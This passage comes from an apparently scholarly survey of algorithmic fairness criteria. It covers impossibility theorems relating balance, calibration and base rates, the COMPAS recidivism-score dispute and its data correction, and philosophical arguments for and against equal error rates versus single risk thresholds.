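The false positive rate in the first group is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 20%. In the second group, the odds of repayment are 3 to 7, so to have the same predictive value, 85.7%, and the same true positive rate, the group would need a false positive rate of 3/7 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 5.7%. The bank could then approve only 4 of the 70 people who would default, instead of the 14 it approves now, and it may lack the information to identify the others. It could instead lower the first group's predictive value to 63.2%, to match the second group's current value, by approving 28 of the 40 people there who would default.

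When two groups have equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of the positive outcome. Here that ratio is 3.5 to 1 however accurate the bank is, unless it approves no defaulters. The group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate, which helps it in lending but hurts it in risk assessment. Chouldechova used this result to explain the unequal error rates of COMPAS, whose high-risk labels were about equally reliable for black and white defendants.

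When base rates differ, a balanced rule can have predictive parity only if it approves nobody who would repay or nobody who would default. In practice, a cautious bank might do the second by approving half of the people in each group who would repay, and no one else. Its rule is balanced, and every approved applicant repays. But 30 of the 70 people it refuses in the first group would have repaid (43%), compared with 15 of the 85 it refuses in the second (18%), so a refusal is a much stronger sign of default in the second group.

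### The exact exceptions for decision rules

Dimitrakakis and colleagues use a stricter condition that would rule out this difference. They call a decision rule calibrated if the outcome is independent of the group once the decision is known. For the bank, this means that repayment rates are equal across groups among approved applicants, and also among refused ones.

If a rule is both balanced and calibrated in this sense, then for every decision a and outcome y that occur together,

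P(z | a) = P(z | a, y) = P(z | y)

The first equality comes from calibration and the second from balance. Suppose the bank approves some people who would repay and some who would not. Then the first group's share of the approved applicants equals its share of all those who would repay, and also its share of all those who would not. The last two shares are therefore equal, so the base rates are equal.

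Dimitrakakis and colleagues allow for two kinds of exception: the group is independent of the outcome, or some decision never occurs with some outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, one missing combination is not enough for an exception. The cautious bank approves some repayers but no defaulters. Because it refuses the other repayers as well as all defaulters, the equalities still link repayers to defaulters, and the bank fails the calibration condition.

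*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) gives a general test. It uses a graph with a point for each decision and each outcome, and a line between a decision and an outcome if they ever occur together. If the graph is connected, balance and calibration can both hold only if the group is independent of the decision and the outcome taken together. With two decisions and two outcomes, the graph is disconnected only if the bank is always right or always wrong. A balanced rule can therefore be calibrated only in those two cases or when base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, every balanced rule is also calibrated in this sense.

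Equal selection rates also conflict with this kind of calibration, even when prediction is perfect. If the bank approves the same share of each group, and repayment rates match across groups among both the approved and the refused, then the groups' overall repayment rates must match. Predictive parity alone is compatible with equal selection rates. The bank could approve 30 people from each group, of whom 24 in each group repay, but it would then approve 40% of those who would repay in the first group and 80% in the second.

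These conflicts also limit what developers can achieve by altering a model's internal summaries of people. Parikh and colleagues prove that if base rates differ and the summaries look alike across groups among people with the same outcome, the model cannot have equal selection rates. Under the same conditions, it also cannot be calibrated by group if every combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs.

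### A budget for imbalance and miscalibration

The theorems so far describe which conditions can hold together, but a bank that must violate some of them also needs to know by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for globally calibrated scores. Among all applicants given the same such score, the share who repay equals the score, but the share within each group may differ from it. The bank gets a globally calibrated score by giving every approved applicant 0.766 and every refused one 0.170.

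They measure imbalance by the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration by the difference between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score. Each difference is weighted by the share of the population it concerns, times g(1 − g), where g is the first group's share of those people. Differences therefore count most where many people are involved and the groups are evenly mixed. The identity is

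weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(first group | would repay) − P(first group | would not repay)]

The mean squared error is the average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The proof splits up covariances, which measure how two quantities vary together. Let G be 1 for members of the first group and 0 for the others, and let d be the bracket on the right. The weighted miscalibration equals Cov(y, G) − Cov(s, G), because Cov(s, G) is the part of Cov(y, G) that a globally calibrated score accounts for. The weighted imbalance equals Cov(s, G) minus the part of that covariance that comes from the outcome, which is Var(y)·(s₁ − s₀)·d. Adding the two cancels Cov(s, G) and, since Cov(y, G) is Var(y)·d, leaves Var(y)·[1 − (s₁ − s₀)]·d. For a globally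 calibrated score, Var(y)·(s₁ − s₀) is the variance of the score, and subtracting it from Var(y) gives the mean squared error, so the sum is the mean squared error times d.

For the bank, the mean squared error is 0.159. The first group makes up 66.7% of those who would repay and 36.4% of those who would not, a difference of 0.303, so the budget is 0.159 × 0.303 = 0.048. Because the rule is balanced, the whole budget has to appear as unequal repayment rates. The table compares the pooled scores with the scores calibrated separately for each group.

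| | Pooled scores | Scores calibrated for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score, would repay | 0 | 0.216 |
| Gap in average score, would not repay | 0 | 0.186 |
| Gap in repayment rate, approved | 0.226 | None |
| Gap in repayment rate, refused | 0.176 | None |
| Mean squared error | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| Weighted total | 0.048 | 0.045 |

Calibrating the scores for each group moves the entire budget from miscalibration to imbalance. It also shrinks the budget slightly, because using group membership makes the scores more accurate. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows from the identity. If imbalance and miscalibration are both zero, either the mean squared error is zero or the groups have equal base rates.

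Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score has a smaller budget to distribute. But the terms are signed, so violations can cancel, as they do in some measures of distance from balance. Suppose two groups each contain 50 people who would repay a loan and 50 who would not. The bank approves 40 of the repayers and 10 of the others in the first group, and 30 and 20 in the second. The base rates are equal, so the budget is zero. Yet the true positive rates are 80% and 60%, and the false positive rates are 20% and 40%. Repayers are better off in the first group and the others are better off in the second, by 20 percentage points each, so the two terms cancel. The differences in repayment rates cancel in the same way. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that such offsets may not be ethically acceptable, and suggest that a regulator who cares about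 the largest gap should target it directly.

### What fairness methods did to the budget

Elzayn and Goldin ran two experiments on COMPAS, the Adult census data, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. In the first, they trained four standard kinds of model on more and more features, adjusting the scores each time to make them globally calibrated. The measured total closely matched the value given by the identity. Because the identity is a theorem, this match mainly shows that samples of this size are large enough to estimate the terms reliably. As they added features, the total fell fairly steadily, but how it was split between imbalance and miscalibration changed, and some terms changed sign.

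The second experiment, which is more informative about practice, tested methods from the toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360, including several that aim at balance, and a model built for the study with a penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. As the penalty on imbalance grew, imbalance fell, but miscalibration rose by more, so the total increased.

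Penalizing only the gap among people with the positive outcome also shrank the gap among people with the negative outcome on some datasets, but on COMPAS the second gap changed sign and grew in the other direction. A developer who aims only for equal opportunity can therefore improve or worsen balance among people with the negative outcome, depending on the data.

### Outcomes with more than two values

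The conflict with demographic parity arises only because there are two outcomes. Suppose instead that borrowers can repay on time, repay late or default. The shares are 40%, 20% and 40% in the first group, and 30%, 40% and 30% in the second. In both groups, a bank approves 90% of those who would repay on time, 50% of those who would repay late and 10% of those who would default. Its decisions are balanced and informative, yet it approves exactly half of each group. The first group has more of both the best and the worst borrowers, and under this rule the two differences offset.

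Calibration and balance can coexist too. In a counterexample from Elzayn and Goldin, the outcome, which we can think of as the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bank knows only whether the borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. The first group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half the groups have the same distribution of outcomes. Each prediction is therefore right on average for both groups, so the score is calibrated. It is also balanced, because people with the same outcome always get the same prediction. Both properties hold even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ, at 0.7 and 0.3.

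The example works because the bank never puts a borrower in the wrong half and the groups differ only in how many members they have in each half. If the bank sometimes made this mistake, equally often in both groups, a high prediction would be wrong more often for the second group, and calibration would fail. So the bank still has to predict perfectly which half each borrower belongs to, which few lenders could do.

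Elzayn and Goldin also prove when the conflict returns. With more than two outcomes, the budget is the covariance between the first group's share at each outcome and the average prediction error there. An imperfect score can have a budget of zero, because errors at different outcomes can cancel. But if the score is imperfect and the group is related to the outcome, the budget cannot be zero when two conditions hold: the group's share never changes direction as the outcome rises, and the average prediction never changes by more than the outcome does. The counterexample breaks the second condition, since the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes one half. Ordinary predictions usually vary less than outcomes do, so the conflict is likely to remain for them.

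### Can a longer list of criteria settle the matter?

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that an auditor who responds to these conflicts by testing a finite list of compatible criteria cannot certify that two groups are alike, however many criteria are on the list. Each criterion in their main theorem compares the groups' averages of some function of the features, such as income or a model's approval decision. Whenever the groups' features are distributed differently, some criterion outside the list fails, even if every criterion on the list holds and the base rates are equal.

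To show that such groups exist for every list, they start with two identical groups and a list of m criteria. They pick m + 2 separate regions of feature values and change the proportion of the second group that falls in each. The changed proportions must still satisfy the m criteria and add up to 100%. This gives m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns, so the second group can always change without violating any of the criteria.

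This argument works only if the features have infinitely many possible values. A bank that sees only four credit bands can establish that two groups are distributed alike by comparing their shares in three of the bands. In the theorem, any difference between the groups' data also counts as potential unfairness, but many such differences are harmless for a given decision, as Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge. The subtitle's claim about fairness criteria is therefore stronger than the theorem establishes.

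An auditor can fully verify balance for a yes-or-no decision about two groups by checking that the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. For a score with infinitely many possible values, checking error rates at a finite number of cut-offs is not enough, because the rates could still differ at other cut-offs.

The remaining difference may be small. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much of the statistical distance between two groups' features was left after the groups matched on the directions in which the pooled data varied most. Matching on 2 directions for COMPAS, 12 for Adult and 30 for Californian census data left only 10% of the squared distance.

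## The case for requiring equal error rates

When groups have different base rates, a court or bank usually has to choose between equal error rates and decisions that are equally reliable in every group. This choice became a public controversy in 2016, when ProPublica, an American news organization, criticized the COMPAS risk scores for their unequal error rates. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. Defenders of equal error rates have since added more arguments, but some of these support a criterion other than balance.

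### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that started the dispute, reported that American courts were using risk scores at every stage of a case, beginning with setting the bond amount. In Broward County, Florida, officials mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. The tool scores each defendant from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

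*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 pretrial scores, and looked up each person's later record in county files. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, ignoring traffic tickets and some minor violations. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

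Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 44.8%. For white defendants, the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. False negatives were more common for white defendants, as 47.7% of white reoffenders had a low score, compared with 28.0% of black reoffenders. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger relative gap. After they adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

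Northpointe instead compared people with the same label. In ProPublica's data, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants with a medium or high score were not arrested again, so the label was slightly more reliable for black defendants. The company also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy, which was 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

Neither side noticed a mistake in the data, which many researchers later used to test fairness methods. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data. Without them, the overall rate of reoffending falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

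| | Black, ProPublica | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| New arrest, among medium or high scores | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| No new arrest, among low scores | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

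The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's case more, since about half of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest, and the racial gap in the label's reliability grows from about 4 points to 6. All these figures are based on arrests, though, and the police may catch offenders from one group more often than from another.

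### The same conduct and the same chance of a mistake

ProPublica's complaint is based on comparing people who go on to behave alike. Two defendants who would both stay out of trouble seem to have the same claim to release. If such defendants of one race stay in jail about twice as often as those of another, the court seems to treat the first group worse. The strength of this complaint depends on what a high score leads to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same false positives would not seem unfair to black inmates if a high score brought them helpful services instead of prison.

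The complaint is less clear about whose chance of a mistake it concerns. The 44.8% rate at which harmless black defendants received a medium or high COMPAS score is a group average, not each defendant's own chance of such a score. The group includes people with very different ages and records, some of whom were almost certain to get a low score. Long therefore objects that a higher error rate in a defendant's group does not raise that defendant's own risk of error.

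Defenders can answer that averages matter for groups such as races, because membership shapes how people can live. If innocent people of one race went to prison more often than innocent people of another, most of us would want to know why, even if no judge looked at race. One possible reason the encyclopedia describes is that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, which the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". For example, living in a poor neighborhood predicts both reoffending and defaulting on a loan, so a poor person who would do neither has trouble showing it.

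### Who pays for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues argue for balance partly because of the incentives it creates. A lender with poor information about a group makes more mistakes about its members, and these mistakes usually harm the members. Under balance, the lender can do no better in any group than in the one it predicts worst. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 20%, it could approve 80% of the people who would repay in one group but only 50% in another. If it keeps that false positive rate, it can approve only 50% in both. To win back the lost business, it has to collect better data about the second group. Hardt and colleagues therefore see balance as shifting the losses from poor prediction from disadvantaged groups to the decision maker.

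However, only part of the burden shifts to the lender. It loses the profit on good loans, but the people in the first group whom it now refuses lose the loans themselves. The incentive also depends on the decision maker caring about the lost accuracy. A lender does, but a jail may care little that it holds harmless people, and the company that sold it the scores may care even less. To avoid harming one group merely to match another, Lazar and Stone, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

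Another advantage of balance, according to Hardt and colleagues, is that it always allows perfect prediction, although it can make an imperfect predictor less accurate. This is a good reason to prefer balance to demographic parity, which forbids even perfect prediction when base rates differ. But a perfect predictor is also calibrated and has predictive parity, so this is no reason to side with ProPublica against Northpointe.

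A failure of balance also reveals little about its cause, as Hardt and colleagues show with two imaginary scores. In a lending version of their example, one lender sees applicants' financial activity, which is related to their group only through repayment, and something that reveals the group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. Its most accurate score adds points for belonging to the group that repays more often. Another lender sees only applicants' wealth, which fully determines their chance of repaying, and scores them on that. Only the first score looks like profiling, but neither is balanced, and to balance the second, the lender would have to deduct points from the group that repays more often. Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that score, group and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both cases, so an auditor who knows only those three facts about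 each applicant cannot tell the two lenders apart.

### From unequal errors to unequal penalties

Chouldechova works out what unequal error rates would do to defendants under a simple sentencing rule. Everyone with a low-risk label gets the lightest penalty allowed, t_low, and everyone with a high-risk label gets the heaviest, t_high. The average penalty for people in a group who do not reoffend is then t_low plus (t_high − t_low) times the group's false positive rate. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

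gap among non-reoffenders = (t_high − t_low) × (FPR_black − FPR_white)

gap among reoffenders = (t_high − t_low) × (FNR_white − FNR_black)

With ProPublica's error rates and penalties of either zero or twelve months in jail, black defendants who would not reoffend would be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as white ones, and would serve 2.6 months more on average. Among reoffenders, black defendants would serve 2.4 months more on average.

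Chouldechova then simulated sentences for the Broward defendants, using penalty ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines and assuming everyone had the same short record. She tested this all-or-nothing rule and one in which the penalty rises steadily with the score. Under both, black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same later conduct, except at the most serious charge level, which had few cases. Under the steadily rising penalty, average-score balance within each charge level would close the gap.

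Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offenses and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The gap also appeared among people with short records who faced only minor charges.

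Chouldechova warns in an earlier version of her paper that equal overall error rates may not be enough. Suppose 100 black and 100 white defendants would not reoffend, and half of each group has no prior record. The tool gives a high-risk label to 10 of the black defendants without a record and 20 of those with one. For white defendants the numbers are 5 and 25. Both groups have a false positive rate of 30%, but a black defendant without a record is twice as likely to get the label as a white one. Chouldechova concludes that people have to decide how fine the comparison should be. They cannot just make it as fine as possible, because any tool that ignores race will have equal error rates among people who match on every feature it uses.

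The penalty analysis shows that unequal error rates can do harm, but whether that harm is unfair depends on whom we compare. Under both simulated rules, defendants with the same charge and score receive the same sentence regardless of race. The racial gap appears only when we group defendants by what they did later, which the judge could not have known.

### What to believe and how to act

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues for looking at errors because fairness usually concerns what a judge does rather than what the judge should believe about a defendant. Equal predictive accuracy, the kind of measure Northpointe relied on, ensures that a score means the same thing in every group, so it concerns belief. To act on a score, a court has to decide how many harmless people it would hold to avoid releasing one dangerous person, and it should weigh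 the two mistakes the same way for everyone.

Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives. ProPublica's data included 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, a ratio of 1.5. Among white defendants, it included 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, a ratio of 0.76. On the face of it, the county was twice as willing to risk holding a harmless person if the person was black. Babic and Johnson King similarly treat unequal ratios as initial evidence that a decision maker does not care equally about both groups.

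But this argument separates belief from action too sharply, because what a score means affects how fairly a judge acts on it. If a high score means a 60% risk in one group and a 40% risk in another, a judge who treats everyone with that score alike will detain members of the second group on weaker grounds.

Hellman's measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, also differs from balance. It equals (1 − p)·FPR / (p·FNR), where p is the base rate, so it can differ between groups even when their error rates match. The bank in the first example approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, so its rule is balanced. But it made 8 false positives and 12 false negatives in one group, and 14 and 6 in the other, which gives ratios of 0.67 and 2.33. Correcting the COMPAS data similarly raises the ratios to about 2.1 for black defendants and 1.1 for white defendants, although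 the tool is the same and its error rates hardly change.

Because these ratios depend on base rates, Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. A court could weigh the two mistakes the same way for everyone and still produce different ratios across groups. She adds that more accurate algorithms would reduce the unfairness, and that designers hold back from improving accuracy partly because they wrongly assume the law never lets them use race.

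### When the outcome is the right basis for comparison

A principle known as fair equality of chances makes the choice of comparison explicit. It applies to procedures that aim at a just result but sometimes miss it, as criminal trials do. Let j stand for whatever gives a person a claim to some benefit, such as need, and u for the benefit the person receives. The procedure is fair only if people with equal claims can expect equal benefits whatever their group, so that

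E(u | j, z) is the same for every group z.

The principle applies only to groups that matter widely in social life, such as races and sexes. If a procedure happens to favor people born on even dates, some people lose out undeservedly, but the procedure is not unfair under this principle.

If people with equal claims to a benefit should have the same chance of it in every group, balance follows when the outcome determines who has a claim and the decision itself is the benefit. Suppose a city pays heating bills, and only households that would otherwise go cold have a claim to the money. Those households should then have the same chance of a payment in every racial group, and so should the households that would have stayed warm anyway. Under other assumptions, the same principle leads to other criteria. When a diving school tells customers that they are fit to dive, the benefit is coming back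 safely, and everyone the school clears has an equal claim to it. Cleared customers should then be equally likely to return safely in every group, which is predictive parity.

Whether the principle supports balance in pretrial release depends on what gives a defendant a claim to go free. If the claim rests on the fact that the defendant would not reoffend, the principle supports balance. If every defendant has the same claim because no court has convicted any of them, j is the same for everyone, and the principle requires equal release rates. It also matters whether the decision affects everyone equally. One defendant may lose a job after a week in jail while another loses very little, so equal detention rates may not mean equal harm. The principle shows what defenders of balance must assume, but it cannot establish those assumptions.

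One doubtful assumption is that what a person later does shows what they deserved. Reoffending depends partly on chance, so of two people with the same 30% risk, one may reoffend and the other may not. Some philosophers who think procedural fairness (fairness in how an institution reaches its decisions) requires equalized odds have therefore revised the criterion. They compare people who qualify for the same treatment when the decision is made. If qualifying depends on a settled fact, such as guilt or having a disease, the revised criterion is the same as balance. If it depends on how dangerous someone is, the revised criterion compares people with the same real chance of reoffending.

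The same decisions can pass one version and fail the other. Suppose a court may hold anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 50%, and it has a tool that gives everyone's exact chance. In one group, 50 people have a 60% chance and 50 have a 20% chance. In the other group, 20 people have a 60% chance and 80 have a 20% chance. The court holds everyone with a 60% chance. Of the 60 people in the first group who turn out not to reoffend, it has held 20, or 33%. In the second group, it has held 8 of 72, or 11%. The decisions are not balanced, but they pass the revised test because the court has treated everyone as their risk warrants. The revision thus avoids Hedden's objection that even a perfectly informed predictor can have unequal error rates.

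But nobody can observe a defendant's real chance of reoffending, and philosophers disagree about what such a chance is for a single person. Auditors see only who reoffended. The gap that ProPublica found could come from different spreads of real risk in the two groups, or from a tool that overstates the risk of harmless black defendants, and auditors cannot tell which from the error rates alone. The revised criterion still conflicts with calibration in most cases where base rates differ. Anyone who accepts it gives up balance as the standard for predictions of future conduct and can treat unequal error rates only as a warning sign.

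### Calibration and ordinary hiring

One can also defend balance by denying that fairness requires its main rival, equal reliability of judgments across groups. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are. The committee's judgments are balanced, but its approvals are much less reliable for women.

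Researchers often test employers for bias by sending identical applications under male and female names. Such a test would find no bias here, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that the committee is fair. If it is, calibration cannot be necessary for fairness in hiring, and anyone who considers it necessary in court has to explain the difference. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that giving every man extra points would bring the two reliability figures closer together. If calibration were necessary, men could still complain of bias against them until the gap closed, even while the committee was favoring them.

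He considers several possible differences between the cases, including that courts use algorithms, impose harms and act for the state. To test the first, he imagines a company that fills one job by committee and another by an algorithm that reaches the same verdict on each applicant as the committee would. It is hard to see how applicants could have a complaint about one but not the other. He tests the remaining differences the same way, changing the detail and finding that his judgment stays the same, so his replies will persuade mainly those who share his reactions.

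The test with identical applications does not support balance either. COMPAS does not use race, so it would give the same score to two defendants who differed only in race, and would pass the test. If passing is enough to show that a committee is fair, it should be enough for COMPAS too, despite its unequal error rates. People may approve of the committee because it treats identical applications alike, without caring whether its error rates match.

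Lippert-Rasmussen accepts Long's objection to the view that fairness requires equal error rates, and uses the same reasoning to argue against requiring calibration. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of being wrongly approved by the committee, and would have the same chance as a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were a woman just because approvals are less reliable for women. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that fairness requires neither equal error rates nor calibration, and that unequal reliability is no sign of unfairness when it merely reflects different base rates. On this view, a court could equalize its error rates without wronging the group whose scores became less favorable, but he leaves open whether it should, because courts also have to prevent crime.

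## The case for calibrated predictions and one threshold

Many critics of balance think that a court or bank treats people fairly if it estimates each person's risk as accurately as it can and applies the same cut-off to everyone, even if error rates then differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe this as treating similarly risky people similarly, and note that the makers of risk tools have long worked this way. Philosophers have also argued that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves.

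### Where the cut-off comes from

A court deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial can make two mistakes. It can detain someone who would have committed no violent crime, or release someone who goes on to commit one. Suppose the first mistake does harm F and the second does harm M, each measured against the right decision for that person. Detaining someone with risk r then does an expected harm of (1 − r)·F, and releasing them does an expected harm of r·M. Detention is the better choice when

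r > F / (F + M)

If wrongly releasing someone is three times as bad as wrongly detaining someone, the cut-off is 25%. If F and M are the same for everyone, the cut-off is too. A lower cut-off for one race would mean the court cared less about wrongly detaining people of that race.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that detaining everyone above a single risk threshold prevents more violent crime than any other rule with the same number of detentions. If a rule detains one person and releases a riskier one, the court can swap them and prevent more crime without detaining more people. Only a single threshold leaves no such swaps. If the court must also have equal false positive rates, the best rule has a threshold for each group, and these will rarely be the same.

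### Why one cut-off gives unequal error rates

Under a single cut-off, a group's error rates depend on how risk is spread among its members. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. Half of the first group has a 90% risk and half has a 10% risk, while the second group is split evenly between 60% and 40%. The base rate is therefore 50% in both groups, and the court's scores are calibrated because it knows these risks exactly.

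| Per 100 people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would reoffend | 45 | 30 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 5 | 20 |
| Released, would reoffend | 5 | 20 |
| Released, would not reoffend | 45 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

A harmless person in the second group is four times as likely to go to jail, although the court applies the same standard to both groups. This happens because everyone in the second group is close to the cut-off, where mistakes are common. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is right at the cut-off. Error rates also count people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same.

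Base rates are equal here, so the gap does not come from the incompatibility theorem. If the court cannot learn more about the second group, it can balance its decisions only by making more mistakes in the first group. For example, it could match the second group's error rates by releasing 37.5% of the people with a 90% risk and detaining 37.5% of those with a 10% risk.

In real data, base rates usually differ as well. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. A higher false positive rate may therefore reflect a higher base rate rather than a lower cut-off. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that the best rule violates equal false positive rates for almost every distribution of risk within the groups. The theorem concerns exact equality, though, so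 it does not show that the gaps are usually large.

A group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. Suppose a court detains 20 of 100 harmless black defendants. Police then start arresting black people for minor drug offenses, and the court releases all 100 of the new defendants, who are also harmless. The false positive rate drops from 20% to 10%, although nobody has benefited and 100 more people have been arrested.

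Corbett-Davies and Goel also use the spread of risk to answer Hardt and colleagues, who argued that equal error rates give decision makers a reason to collect better data. In the Broward data, predictions of violent crime were about equally good for both races. If we pick one reoffender and one non-reoffender at random, the model gives the reoffender the higher score 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% of the time among white ones. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately worsened the predictions for black defendants by giving some low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal when the 76% had fallen to 57%, little better than the 50% that guessing would give. So a court could equalize false positive rates by discarding information, but this would not satisfy balance, because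 the court would identify a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

### What equal error rates would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) used ProPublica's data to estimate how much less violent crime is prevented when decisions must meet a fairness condition. Their sample was 3,377 black and white defendants, and their outcome was arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model on everything in the data except race, because COMPAS scores are coarse and were not fitted to the county. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share with a medium or high COMPAS score. For each fairness condition, they found the cut-offs that prevented the most violent crime and compared the results with those of a single cut-off. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model on 70% of the defendants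 and testing the rules on the rest.

| Condition | Share of detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under equal false positive rates, about 4 in every 100 defendants would be in jail in place of riskier people. A balanced rule must also equalize true positive rates, so it would do at least as much harm. But the single cut-off detains black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants, 40% against 18%. Among people with no later arrest for violence, the rates are 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear which approach is best in any given situation.

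The sample has the flaw that Barenstein found in ProPublica's own analysis, so it probably overstates how common violent reoffending is. It is hard to say whether this makes the 7% too high or too low.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates can even harm the groups they are meant to protect. If the right cut-off in Broward County is 25%, the best way to equalize false positive rates is to use cut-offs of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its statement that white defendants face the stricter standard.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% then go to jail although releasing them would be better, while black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% go free. Since most victims of violence know their attacker, the resulting crimes mostly hurt black communities.

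This assumes that jail is no worse for black defendants and their communities than for white ones. If it is worse, black defendants should have a higher cut-off, as Corbett-Davies and Goel accept. But that cut-off would depend on how much harm jail does, and would equalize error rates only by coincidence.

The argument is more convincing when the downsides of a decision fall almost entirely on the people it is about. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give the example of diabetes tests, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 79% of the Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who do not. To equalize these rates, doctors would have to stop testing some Asian Americans who would benefit or start testing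 some white Americans who would not, and either change would make some patients worse off without helping anyone.

Even these authors treat the single cut-off as a starting point, because they want people to judge a policy by its consequences. They note that a lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. A college may also depart from a single cut-off, since it chooses a whole class and the students benefit from its diversity.

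### A student's complaint

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, thinks equal false positive rates are not part of fairness. On his view, fairness gives no reason to accept these drawbacks, though it might if equal rates were part of it.

His main example is a course taught in two sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1.

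Long thinks the complaint fails, because the teacher uses the same grading procedure in both sections and Filbert would have fared no better in section 1. Suppose she had graded section 1 a little more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. The false positive rate in section 1 would be 15%, still far below the 40% in section 2, so choosing by that rate would lead Filbert to section 1 even though he would now have reason to prefer section 2.

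Long turns this into a general argument:

1. A higher false positive rate in a group gives its members no reason to wish that they belonged to another group.
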